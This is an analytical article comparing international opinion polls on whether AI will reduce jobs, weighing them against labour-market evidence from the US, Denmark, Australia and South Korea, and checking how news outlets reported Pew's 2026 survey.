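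People's views of AI's effects so far can differ from their expectations for the future. YouGov also asked how AI had affected job security so far. More people saw a positive effect than a negative one in Italy, by 6 points, and in Spain, by 10. Yet in both countries, the most common expectation was that AI would destroy more jobs than it created.

Verasight asked about ten years and Pew about 20, but other differences between the questions could hide the effect of the time horizon. The results were similar, with 68% of Americans agreeing with Verasight's statement and 71% telling Pew they expected fewer jobs. People tend to agree with statements put to them, which probably raised the Verasight figure. The words "widespread job losses" may have lowered it, because someone who expects a small decline could answer "fewer jobs" to Pew and disagree with Verasight.

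Pew's "not sure" option probably lowered the share who predicted fewer jobs, because some of the people who chose it would otherwise have made a prediction. In Verasight's poll, 21% chose a neutral option, and that group probably includes both people who had no idea and people who expected moderate losses. Pew's survey separates the 10% who thought AI would not make much difference from the 14% who were not sure.

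A question about job losses alone will usually produce a higher figure than one about the total number of jobs, because some people expect AI to both eliminate and create jobs. In the survey that Human Resources Online describes, 65% on average thought AI may lead to job losses and 43% thought it would create new jobs. The two add up to 108%, so at least 8% must have said both. Those answers are consistent, since AI could eliminate jobs in call centres and create others in data centres. In Pew's survey, people who expected both had to decide which effect would be larger.

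Comparisons also depend on which group each percentage is based on. In the 2023 edition of the Ipsos Monitor, 36% of workers expected AI to replace their current job, according to Ipsos' *AI is making the world more nervous*. In the Gallup International poll, 36% also worried about their own job, but that percentage is based on a group that includes the 14% who were not in the workforce. Excluding them, the share would be 36/86, or about 42%.

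### The same country in several polls

Gallup International reports each country's result as a net score, the percentage of people who are worried minus the percentage who are unworried. This gives only a range for the percentage who are worried. The Philippines scored +61, so between 61% and about 80% of people there were worried. The lower figure assumes that nobody was unworried, and the higher one assumes that everyone gave one of the two answers, splitting about 80% to 20%. The third column of the table uses this method.

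| Country | Pew: fewer jobs | Gallup International: worried about own job | Other polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 76% | – | 66% expect more jobs lost than created (YouGov) |
| United Kingdom | 61% | – | 66% expect more jobs lost than created (YouGov) |
| Sweden | under 60% | 28% or less | – |
| Singapore | under 60% | – | 67% say AI may lead to job losses (Human Resources Online) |
| Indonesia | under 60% | 36–68% | 85% say AI may lead to job losses (Human Resources Online) |
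| Philippines | under 50% | 61–80% | 81% say AI may lead to job losses (Human Resources Online) |

In Pew's survey, "not sure" was a more common answer in the Philippines, so the Philippine share must be under 50%. Yet the country had the highest net worry of the 61 in the Gallup International survey and of the 29 in the 2024 International Social Survey Programme data. Many Filipinos work in call centres and other outsourced services, so they can easily picture AI taking over particular jobs.

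In all three Asian countries, the question that asked only about job losses produced a higher figure than Pew's. The gap is at least 7 points in Singapore, 25 in Indonesia and 31 in the Philippines. Wording probably explains much of the gap, but the samples may differ too. Online polls in middle-income countries often reach mainly educated people in cities, who were more likely to expect job losses in Pew's survey.

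Worry about one's own job follows a similar geographical pattern in polls taken several years apart. In the 2023 Ipsos survey, workers in Southeast Asia were the most likely to expect AI to replace their job, and those in Northern Europe were the least likely. In the Gallup International survey, Southeast Asia again had the highest net worry of any region, at +27, while Estonia, Sweden, Norway and Denmark had the four lowest country scores, from −45 to −42. The two firms asked different questions, so the similar results are unlikely to be an accident of wording.

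The Gallup International survey, like the European Commission's, found that people with less education were more worried about their own jobs. Their net score was +1, compared with −14 among the more educated.

Wording alone can't explain the differences between YouGov and Pew in Australia and the United Kingdom. YouGov's figure is 10 points lower than Pew's in Australia and 5 points higher in the United Kingdom. If YouGov's wording simply produced higher or lower figures, both countries should differ in the same direction. The British gap is only slightly larger than chance could produce with samples of 1,000, but the Australian gap is about twice as large. Opinion could have changed between August 2025 and spring 2026, or the firms may have reached different kinds of Australians.

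*Mass unemployment, civil unrest* (Desmarais, 2026) reports on another British survey, in which about 70% of people were worried about the economic effects of job losses caused by AI. Researchers at King's College London surveyed more than 4,500 people, including the general public, university students, young adults and employers. The question was about worry over the consequences of job losses, so the result doesn't mean that pessimism in the United Kingdom rose from Pew's 61% to 70%.

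The polls agree more on whether the public expects job losses than on how many people do. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, for example, reports that most Americans believe AI will reduce the number of jobs. Majorities in the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom expect AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, and this finding does not depend on Pew's wording. In the Philippines and Indonesia, the share expecting losses can range from a minority or modest majority to more than 80%, depending on the question.

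## Setting the expectation against evidence on jobs

Agreement among polls is evidence of what people expect, not of what will happen to employment. In Pew's survey, 71% of Americans expect fewer jobs. The margin of ±1.8 points applies to that share, not to the number of future jobs, and the 71% is not the probability that the number will fall.

A large group can sometimes estimate something, such as the weight of an ox, better than any one member can. This works when people's mistakes are independent and cancel out. But people form their views on AI and jobs from much the same headlines, so if they are wrong, many of them are probably wrong in the same direction. A respondent may know that her own employer has stopped hiring, but she has no special knowledge of the job market in 2046.

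### How AI can lower or raise the number of jobs

DEWR's *AI and employment in Australia* (2026), a study by the Australian government's employment department, divides the effect of a new technology on jobs into three parts. Employers can use it for tasks people used to do, which reduces the number of workers they need. It can make products cheaper, so that customers buy more of them or spend what they save on something else, which raises demand for the work people still do. It can also create new tasks, and most Americans today work in jobs that did not exist in 1940.

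The effect of cheaper products on jobs depends on how much more people buy. Suppose 100 translators each translate 10 pages a day at $30 a page, and AI lets each translate 20. The cost of a page halves, and translation firms cut the price to $15.

| Demand after the price halves | Pages a day | Translators needed | Daily spending on translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1,000 | 50 | $15,000 |
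| Up 50% | 1,500 | 75 | $22,500 |
| Doubled | 2,000 | 100 | $30,000 |
| Up 150% | 2,500 | 125 | $37,500 |

Productivity rises by the same amount in every row, but the number of translators ranges from 50 to 125. The number of jobs falls if demand grows by less than output per worker and rises if demand grows by more. If the firms kept the price at $30 and took the saving as profit, demand would not grow and they would need only 50 translators.

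The effect on the whole country is usually smaller than the effect on translators. Customers originally spent $30,000 a day on translation. When demand rises by 50%, they spend $7,500 less and can use that money for restaurants or home repairs, which supports jobs there. When demand rises by 150%, they spend $7,500 more and have less for other things.

The example assumes that every page still needs a translator. If AI could do the whole job, extra demand would not add any translators. New tasks also create jobs only if people can do them better or more cheaply than AI. Much of the disagreement about the next 20 years is about whether people will keep that advantage. Optimists expect them to keep it in enough kinds of work, as they did after earlier inventions, while pessimists expect AI to learn new tasks about as fast as they appear.

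Forecasts differ widely as a result. DEWR contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to heavily affect only 5% of jobs within ten years, with Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. In 2025, Amodei said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

### What AI experts and employers expect

In April 2025, Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compared the views of the American public with those of people who work on AI, including their views on jobs over the next 20 years.

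| Answer | US adults, August 2024 | AI experts, August to October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |
| Not much difference | 14% | about 33% |
| More jobs | 5% | 19% |
| Not sure or no answer | about 17% | about 9% |

The experts who expected fewer jobs also outnumbered those who expected more, but only by about two to one, compared with 13 to one among the public. Fewer of the experts were unsure, but that doesn't explain the difference. Among those who gave a definite answer, about 43% of the experts expected fewer jobs, compared with 77% of the public.

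The two groups were closer on some occupations, and 73% of each expected fewer jobs for cashiers. At least 34% of the experts (73 minus 39) therefore expected AI to reduce the number of cashiers but did not predict fewer jobs overall. Experts were more pessimistic than the public about truck drivers (62% expected fewer jobs, compared with 33% of the public) and lawyers (38% compared with 23%).

To find experts, Pew Research Center listed everyone who had presented or published at any of 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The conferences covered business, ethics and government as well as technical research. Pew emailed 7,933 people who appeared to live in the United States, and 1,013 (about 13%) completed the survey. Nobody has a count of all AI experts by age, sex or employer, so Pew could not weight the answers. Pew warns in *Why and how we compared the public’s views of artificial intelligence*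 that the results represent only the experts who responded.

The mix of men and women among respondents can affect a survey's results considerably. When Pew asked about AI's overall effect on the country, 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts expected it to be positive. The figure for all experts was 56%, which implies that roughly three-quarters of them were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%. Answers about jobs may also have depended on the mix.

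The experts' main advantage is in judging what AI will be able to do. They don't necessarily know how customers will respond to lower prices, which decided the outcome for the translators. They also answered in 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since then. The public has become more pessimistic, and the experts may have too.

The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, based on a survey of more than 1,000 large employers in 55 economies, estimated that AI and related information technology would displace 9 million jobs and create 11 million by 2030. The net gain of 2 million is less than 0.2% of the 1.2 billion jobs the forecast covered, so small errors in either number could turn it into a loss. Employers also know their own plans better than those of competitors or future companies. And a forecast to 2030 covers only the start of the 20 years Pew asked about.

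In a more recent account from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, human resources executives say that in jobs where AI can do many of the tasks, its effects are more evident in merged roles and avoided hiring. An employer can stop hiring without laying anyone off, so the people most affected would be those looking for a first job.

### Young workers in American payroll data

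The best-known evidence of such an effect is in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. The sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. The paper divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

The study found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Both figures are probably higher than in the whole economy, because the sample includes only firms that survived.

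Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in data to July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Total employment in this age group fell by only about 2%, so the 19% does not mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs. Growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the decline in exposed ones. The gap came mainly from reduced hiring, as young workers in exposed occupations were not leaving or losing their jobs more often than before. Workers this young make up less than 10% of the sample, so even a large decline among them has little effect on the total across all ages.

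How people use AI also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly helps a person do it. Young workers' employment fell in the first group but not generally in the second. This is consistent with AI replacing some beginners, though it doesn't rule out other causes.

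### Whether AI caused the gap

By the time ChatGPT appeared, interest rates had risen sharply, remote work had become common, and students had missed a lot of school during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these alternative explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in each respect. The table shows how much worse employment growth was for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

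| What the authors adjusted for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points |
| Exposure to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, but education could explain half. The paper argues that adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect, because AI is particularly good at applying textbook knowledge and graduates' jobs may be losing ground as a result. It therefore gives a range of 9 to 18 points. After all three adjustments, the estimate is 8 points with a margin of error of about ±11 points, so the data are compatible with no gap at all.

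The economists Lambert and Schindler found that remote work, which can make beginners harder to train, explained much more of the pattern than AI did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method as closely as they could to the ADP data and still found a link with AI. They think the difference comes from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements.

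Frank, Sabet, Simon and colleagues (2026) also object, in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, that the decline started too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that some of the decline started too early. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others early in the pandemic and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of the loss reversed that gain, but the other 17 took these occupations below their earlier position, and the decline continued for more than three years after the gain was gone. A simple return to normal is therefore unlikely to explain the whole decline, though another lasting change, such as remote work, might.

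The ADP sample may also exaggerate the national effect. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, which is within that survey's margin of error. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, and disagree most on education, health and public administration. The paper attributes part of the difference to a change in the Census Bureau's weighting, but the survey's unweighted gap is still only about 5 points.

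Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say in their summary of *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they cannot yet answer definitively whether AI is causing the changes. The gap for young workers is strong evidence that something is wrong in these occupations and moderate evidence that AI is part of the cause.

### Studies that find little or no overall effect

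Researchers at Yale University's Budget Lab looked for broader disruption in the United States by tracking the mix of occupations, which should shift away from the most vulnerable jobs if AI were replacing workers on a large scale. Brookings reports that the mix was broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. DEWR cites a 2026 edition of the study with the same conclusion. This method would show a collapse in office work, but it could miss losses that were spread evenly across occupations or limited to beginners.

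*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) had better information on who was using AI. The study surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 highly exposed occupations including software development, accounting and teaching, and linked their answers to official records of pay, hours and employment. It used difference-in-differences, comparing changes in outcomes for workers and workplaces that adopted AI chatbots with changes for similar ones that did not.

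Using chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. Early-career employment in exposed occupations also declined in Denmark, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. This seriously challenges the view that AI caused the similar decline in the United States.

However, a comparison of employers can miss some of AI's effects. A firm without AI may lose customers to one that uses it, or stop hiring because it plans to adopt AI next year. Employment would then fall at both kinds of firm, and the difference between them would be close to zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise these problems and add that firms choose whether to adopt AI, so adopters may have differed from other firms before they adopted it. The Danish data also end in December 2024, before AI agents were widely used.

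The Danish survey shows why workers can save time without working fewer hours. RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a summary of the study, reports that 85% of users spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some also had new tasks, such as checking AI's answers or writing rules for its use. The share of users with new tasks was about 8% where the employer took no active steps on AI, and about twice that where it did.

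Other research finds both losses and gains. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine learning programming rose 24%. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes a study by Johnston and Makridis in which employment grew on average in sectors more exposed to AI but declined where AI could directly replace workers.

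### Australia and South Korea

Australia and South Korea tie for the highest share of people expecting fewer jobs, but their recent labour-market data look quite different.

In Australia, employment grew by 5.6% in the most exposed fifth of occupations between November 2022 and February 2026, and by 9.5% in the least exposed fifth. Clerical work was already declining before ChatGPT, so DEWR also compared employment in 355 occupations with their earlier trends. An occupation with exposure one standard deviation above average (higher than in roughly five out of six occupations) had about 2% less employment than its trend implied. The result was not statistically significant when DEWR used two other measures of exposure or left the COVID-19 period out of the earlier trend.

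Employment among Australians aged 20 to 24 has grown slightly faster than among those over 25. Australia's unemployment rate was 4.2% in February 2026, lower than at any time in the decade before the pandemic, and DEWR (2026) put it at 4.4% in May.

In South Korea, people aged 15 to 29 held 285,000 fewer jobs in June 2026 than in July 2022, and 94% of the decline was in industries highly exposed to AI. These figures come from a Bank of Korea study based mainly on pension records, as reported in Asia Business Daily's *AI Accelerates Youth Unemployment* (2026). Youth employment in IT services fell by 31.4%, according to IANS (2026). People in their 50s gained 230,000 jobs over the same period, most of them also in highly exposed industries.

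The 94% is hard to judge without knowing what share of young workers those industries employed at the start. It would be far out of proportion if they employed 60%, but about what one would expect from a general decline if they employed 90%. South Korea also has fewer young people each year, which lowers the number of young workers with or without AI. Asia Business Daily's *AI Expansion Hits Young People Harder... 200,000 Jobs Lost Over Three Years* reports that Oh Samil, who led the research, acknowledged this when discussing earlier results. He has also pointed to heavy hiring after the pandemic and a long-standing preference for experienced staff.

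Australians are as pessimistic as South Koreans, although young Australians' employment has held up. Expectations in the two countries therefore don't closely follow what has happened to young workers there. News from abroad and AI's abilities may influence people more than their own country's statistics.

### What would confirm or refute the majority view

Pew asked whether AI will "lead to" fewer jobs, which most naturally means fewer than there would have been without AI. Nobody will be able to count the jobs that would have existed without AI, and the total number of jobs in 2046 is a poor substitute because it also depends on population.

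Suppose Australia's population grows by 1% a year, making it 22% larger after 20 years, and AI reduces the share of adults in work from today's 64% to 60%. The number of jobs would still rise by about 14% (1.22 × 60/64 = 1.14), even though the majority had been right about AI's effect. In South Korea, the number of jobs could fall sharply even if AI had no effect, because official projections have the population aged 15 to 64 shrinking by about a quarter by the mid-2040s.

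The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job is a better measure, because it adjusts for population size and leaves out most students and pensioners. But it also falls in ordinary recessions. In the United States, it dropped from about 80% to 75% in the recession that began in 2007, and took about a decade to recover. A similar fall in 2030 would not by itself confirm the majority view.

Stronger confirmation would be a fall of several points that lasted through an economic recovery and was largest in the occupations and regions that used AI most. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found would also have to spread beyond beginners. If today's 25-year-olds are as likely to have a job in 2036 as earlier generations were at 35, AI will have delayed their careers rather than ended them. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) updates the American figures by age and exposure to AI every month,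 so a spread to older workers should be visible early.

In South Korea, data on wages and vacancies would help separate the effect of AI on employment from that of ageing. If employment falls because there are too few workers, employers should have trouble filling posts and wages should rise. If it falls because AI does the work, vacancies should fall and unemployment should rise.

The majority who expect fewer jobs would be wrong if the share of people in work in 2046 were at or above today's level and there were no sign that it would have been higher without AI. That could happen if AI created as much work as it replaced, if employers used it less than people expected, or if people worked shorter hours. For example, if AI cut the work people needed to do by a fifth and countries moved from a five-day to a four-day week, the number of jobs could stay the same.

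## Checking how the findings were reported

Most people will hear of the survey through news articles, not Pew's tables. Journalists had to fit 37 countries and several questions into a headline, and they changed the meaning of some results. They reported an expectation of fewer jobs as a fear of losing them, and a comparison covering only 12 places as a result of "Pew's latest survey".

Pew released its report at 10 a.m. Washington time on 17 September 2026. Horváth's article for the Hungarian site 444 was published less than a minute later, so 444 had presumably received an advance copy. АПН published later that day, as did Southern in Search Engine Journal, a trade site for online marketers. CGTN and the technology site TechSpot published on 18 September, and Euronews and The News International on 19 September.

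The table compares only their headlines and the short summaries that go with them.

| Source | Led with | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Lippert and colleagues (Pew) | More people expect job loss than growth; awareness is growing | Richer against middle-income countries; people who are not sure |
| Horváth | Half of Hungarians expect jobs to disappear; concern has grown in Hungary too | Richer against middle-income countries; people who are not sure |
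| Southern | More people expect AI to cut jobs than add them, especially in high-income countries | People who are not sure |
| АПН | Anxious expectations of AI outweigh positive ones almost everywhere | Jobs; people who are not sure |
| TechSpot | Most of the world expects fewer jobs, and Americans are among the most pessimistic | People who are not sure |
| CGTN | People trust China more than the US or the EU to regulate AI | Jobs; the countries outside the comparison |
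| Euronews | Fear of job losses now outweighs hope of new jobs; uncertainty remains | Differences between countries |
| The News International | Whether people trust China more than the US; job fears vary with income | How few countries answered the question about trust |

A median of 25% answered "not sure" on jobs, the second-highest of the four answers, but only Euronews mentions uncertainty at the top of its article. Horváth and TechSpot give figures for it further down. The News International and АПН leave them out, so their readers could easily assume that everyone who did not expect fewer jobs expected more jobs or no change.

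### How the angle followed the audience

Horváth correctly placed Hungary in the middle of the field. In Hungary, 50% expect AI to lead to fewer jobs, and the median is 46%. The comparison is useful because Horváth also quotes the 76% in Australia and South Korea and the 71% in the United States, and Hungarians would look unusually calm next to those figures alone.

TechSpot asked whether the rest of the world shared Americans' view of AI and jobs, and answered yes. That is broadly right, since in nearly every country more people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than to increase it. But the answer is too simple, because the share of Americans who expect fewer jobs is 25 points above the median.

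Pew did not survey China, so CGTN had no Chinese result on jobs to report. The question about regulation was the obvious choice for its audience because the question was partly about China. It was also a natural choice for The News International, since Pakistan is one of the places where people trust China most. But the article presents trust in China as one of Pew's "key conclusions", while Pew left it out of its headline and subheading and put it in the last chapter before the appendix.

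The same article gives no Pakistani figure on jobs. It also omits a result that sets Pakistan apart from the other 36 countries: 24% of Pakistani respondents expect AI to narrow the gap between rich and poor. АПН's article includes that figure. Russia was not in the survey either, so АПН had no national result to focus on. Its short article is mostly a list of percentages, which makes it one of the more useful for comparing countries.

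### "Globally" and "most of the world"

"More people", in the headline by Lippert and colleagues, could refer to people or to countries, and within the survey it is true of both. Nigeria is the only country where "more jobs" led, by one point, and it has about 5% of the population of the 37 countries. The United States has about 8%, and "fewer jobs" led there by 66 points. Even if the two answers had tied in the other 35 countries, "fewer jobs" would still lead by about 5 points overall when weighted by population (0.08 × 66 − 0.05 × 1).

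"Globally" is looser, because nearly half of the world's people live in countries that Pew did not survey. Southern's headline is the most accurate of the eight because it has no such word and refers to cutting and adding jobs, which is close to the question Pew asked.

The first part of TechSpot's headline, "Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market", is a stronger claim than the survey can support. The 37 countries have roughly 4.4 billion people, or about 53% of the world's population. Even if the share expecting fewer jobs were as high in every one of them as Australia's 76%, that would be only about 40% of the world's people (0.53 × 0.76).

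TechSpot's headline is wrong if "most of the world" means most people, but only loose if it means that "fewer jobs" was the most common answer in most of the countries surveyed. The article itself gives the median of 46%, so readers can see that "fewer jobs" was not the majority answer in the typical country.

### "34 out of 37 countries"

TechSpot also wrote that people who expect fewer jobs outnumber those who expect more in 34 of the 37 countries. But the article names Nigeria as the only country with the opposite result, which leaves 36. The figure 34 is actually the number of countries where "fewer jobs" was the most common of the four answers.

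The statement is wrong as a plain count, but it could be right if it covered only leads larger than the margin of error and if two countries besides Nigeria were too close to call. Pew's appendix would show whether this is the case. Either way, the mistake makes the finding look slightly weaker than it is, so a desire to dramatize the finding can't explain it.

A few days later, the same numbers appeared in news coverage of a different poll, with a very different message. On 22 September, Gallup published Diego-Rosell's article on its own poll, under a headline about widespread optimism. The next day, Chalfant reported in Semafor, an American news site, that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup had polled. A reader who remembers only "34 out of 37" could easily attribute it to the wrong poll.

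Gallup's more detailed results are also less positive than the headline. Chalfant reports that majorities in 25 countries think AI will improve their daily lives, but majorities in only 18 think it will be good for their country. The daily-life figures cover only adults who are aware of AI. If 60% of a country's adults have heard of AI and 55% of those expect it to improve their lives, the optimists are a majority of those counted but only 33% of all adults.

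### "Now outweighs"

Euronews used the headline "Fear of AI job losses now outweighs hope of new jobs". Most readers will take "now" to mean that hope used to be ahead, though it can also mean "at present". Pew has no evidence that hope was ever ahead. It had asked the question before only in the United States, where "fewer jobs" already led "more jobs" by 64% to 5% in August 2024. "Now" is therefore misleading for the United States and has no basis in the other 36 countries.

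Euronews gave the article a second title for social media, which leaves out the word. The Spanish version has an equivalent (*ya*), but the French and German versions do not. The English summary even suggests the opposite by saying that fear and uncertainty "remain present worldwide".

The summary also places the findings "in the midst of calls for an AI development slowdown". The News International likewise calls the survey timely because Dario Amodei and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had recently spoken in favour of slowing down. Both accounts fit the publication date, but the interviews had ended months earlier.

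The word "now" can mislead even when earlier figures exist. In August, TechSpot reported that 52% of Americans were "now" more concerned than excited about AI, but Pew's topline shows the same 52% for the summer of 2023.

Chalfant's headline, "Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI", has a similar problem. It could mean that adults feel more positive than negative, which is what Gallup found, or that they feel more positive than before.

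### From "fewer jobs" to "fear"

Pew asked people to predict AI's effect on jobs, but several journalists reported the answers as feelings. Euronews wrote of fear and hope, The News International of "job-loss anxiety", and TechSpot of fears that were intensifying in the United States. Some people who expect fewer jobs surely are afraid. But a headline about fear describes South Koreans badly, because 76% of them expect fewer jobs while at most about a fifth of adults there are mainly concerned about AI in daily life.

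Euronews' title for social media contrasts fear of job loss with "AI job creation excitement". Pew asked about excitement in a separate question on daily life but did not ask whether people were excited about new jobs.

Translation changed the meaning further. Euronews' Italian and Polish headlines used the ordinary phrases for losing one's own job (*perdere il lavoro* and *utrata pracy*). Polls by YouGov and Gallup International show that far fewer people worry about losing their own job than expect their country to have fewer jobs.

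Pew's wording also departs from the survey question in places. "Job loss" can mean that some people lose their jobs while others find new ones, but the question was about the total number of jobs. The title of a Pew chart on the American results refers to AI taking "people's jobs", although the line beneath it gives the question correctly.

### The 12 places behind CGTN's headline

CGTN's headline was "China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI", followed by "in Pew's latest survey". According to the summary, the comparison was "among 12 countries and regions". The survey covered 37 countries, so this leaves out two-thirds of them.

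Pew probably asked about trust only in the 12 places that were not in its 2025 survey: Bangladesh, Chile, Colombia, Ghana, Malaysia, Pakistan, Peru, the Philippines, Singapore, Sri Lanka, Thailand, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. That group excludes the United States and all EU members, as well as Japan, Australia and India, where opinions of China have often been poor. The 12 places have about 820 million people, less than a fifth of the population of all 37.

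The claim is doubtful even within this group. The News International names five places where people trust China more than either the US or the EU. (The list appears to have six because a stray comma splits the West Bank and East Jerusalem in two.) If the list is complete, China was not ahead of both the US and the EU in any of the other seven. It could still have the highest median, as it does across the seven middle-income countries for which the article gives figures.

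Pew Research Center had found the year before that China came last of the three in the other 25 countries. Nothing in CGTN's headline is invented, but anyone who reads only the headline will get the wrong idea of world opinion. An accurate headline would be "China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI in five of 12 places".

The News International also changed the question slightly, referring to trust in China to regulate AI "responsibly" where Pew's word is "effectively". Someone may well think a powerful government could enforce its AI rules effectively without thinking it would use them responsibly.

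### 42,000 people or 50,000

Horváth reports more than 42,000 people in 37 countries, interviewed between early February and mid-May. The News International reports more than 50,000, interviewed between February and June. Horváth's total probably leaves out the Americans, and including them would bring it to about 46,000.

The News International gives the right dates, but its total number of respondents seems to be about 4,000 too high. If Pew used two waves of its American panel in the report, counting the second wave would account for nearly all of the difference. Otherwise, the figure is probably a mistake.

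The difference hardly matters for the results, because the percentages are for separate countries, most with around 1,000 respondents and a margin of error of about ±3 points. A large total can make the survey seem more precise than that, since a single random sample of 50,000 people would have a margin of about ±0.4 points.

### Other statements

| Statement | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The results differ between nations with "higher and lower GDPs" (TechSpot) | Wrong | Pew groups countries by national income per person. India's GDP is more than twice Australia's, but India is a middle-income country. |
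| The US is the third most pessimistic country on jobs (TechSpot) | Right as a ranking, loose as a finding | The American lead over Greece is within the margin of error. |
| Only in Israel are more people mainly excited than mainly concerned (TechSpot) | Probably right for clear leads | АПН lists four more countries, where the lead may be within the margin of error. |
| Young people worry about job losses more often than older people do (АПН) | Too broad | This is true in a number of countries. In the US, people under 30 are level with those aged 30 to 64. |
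| Those who expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor were in the majority (Horváth) | Wrong in 35 countries | Only South Korea and Australia have majorities. Elsewhere it was at most the most common answer. |
| Opinion on AI's general role is "evenly divided" (The News International) | Wrong | The two medians are for people who are mainly concerned (37%) and people who feel both equally (41%). The mainly excited, a much smaller group in most countries, are missing. |

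### What the journalists added

The most useful addition in the coverage was Horváth's point that the interviews took place before OpenAI's agents broke out and before researchers' warnings put AI at the centre of public debate. The survey therefore can't show how people felt in September, and a later poll with higher figures might be measuring the effect of those events.

Euronews interviewed Moira Fagan, who co-wrote the report, and The News International repeated her explanations less than five hours after Euronews published them. She linked trust in China to its improving image, and the expectation of job losses to awareness of AI. The News International calls this awareness "exposure", but economists use that word for how much AI could affect a job. In their sense, a Kenyan translator who has heard little about AI may still have a highly exposed job.

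TechSpot makes several errors, but it gives all four medians, correctly describes the American rise as 7 percentage points, and mentions that Pew had asked the question before only in the United States. These details gave its readers reason to doubt the "now" in Euronews' headline.

TechSpot's article also includes material that did not come from Pew. It suggests that people in rich countries expect job losses because they fear for white-collar work. This is plausible, but Pew did not ask people for their reasons. The article also cites a survey by the consulting firm Mercer in which 99% of executives expected AI to lead to job cuts within two years. That figure can't be compared with Pew's 71%, because an executive who expects some layoffs may still expect the country to have as many jobs in 20 years.

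### A checklist for reports of such polls

1. **Find the exact question.** Pew asked about the number of jobs in the country, but Euronews' Italian headline was about losing one's own.
2. **Count the countries that answered that question.** CGTN's result came from 12 places in a survey of 37.
3. **Check which answers the writer is comparing.** "Fewer jobs" beat "more jobs" in 36 countries and beat every other answer in 34, and TechSpot mixed up the two counts.
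4. **Look for the people who were not sure.** The News International left them out, although they were a quarter of adults or more in at least 19 countries.
5. **When a headline has "now", look for an earlier figure from the same question.** Euronews could have had one only for the United States.
6. **Compare the interview dates with the news.** Horváth did this, and found that respondents could not have known about the events of the summer.
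7. **Look for the number of people in each country.** The News International's total of more than 50,000 does not make Nigeria's one-point gap any more certain.
8. **Ask whom a percentage leaves out.** Gallup's majorities on daily life cover only adults who are aware of AI.
9. **Check who ran the poll.** Pew and Gallup each polled 37 countries, and journalists reported "34 out of 37" for both.
10. **Separate the findings from the writer's explanation.** The idea that fear for white-collar jobs explains the gap between rich and poorer countries came from TechSpot.
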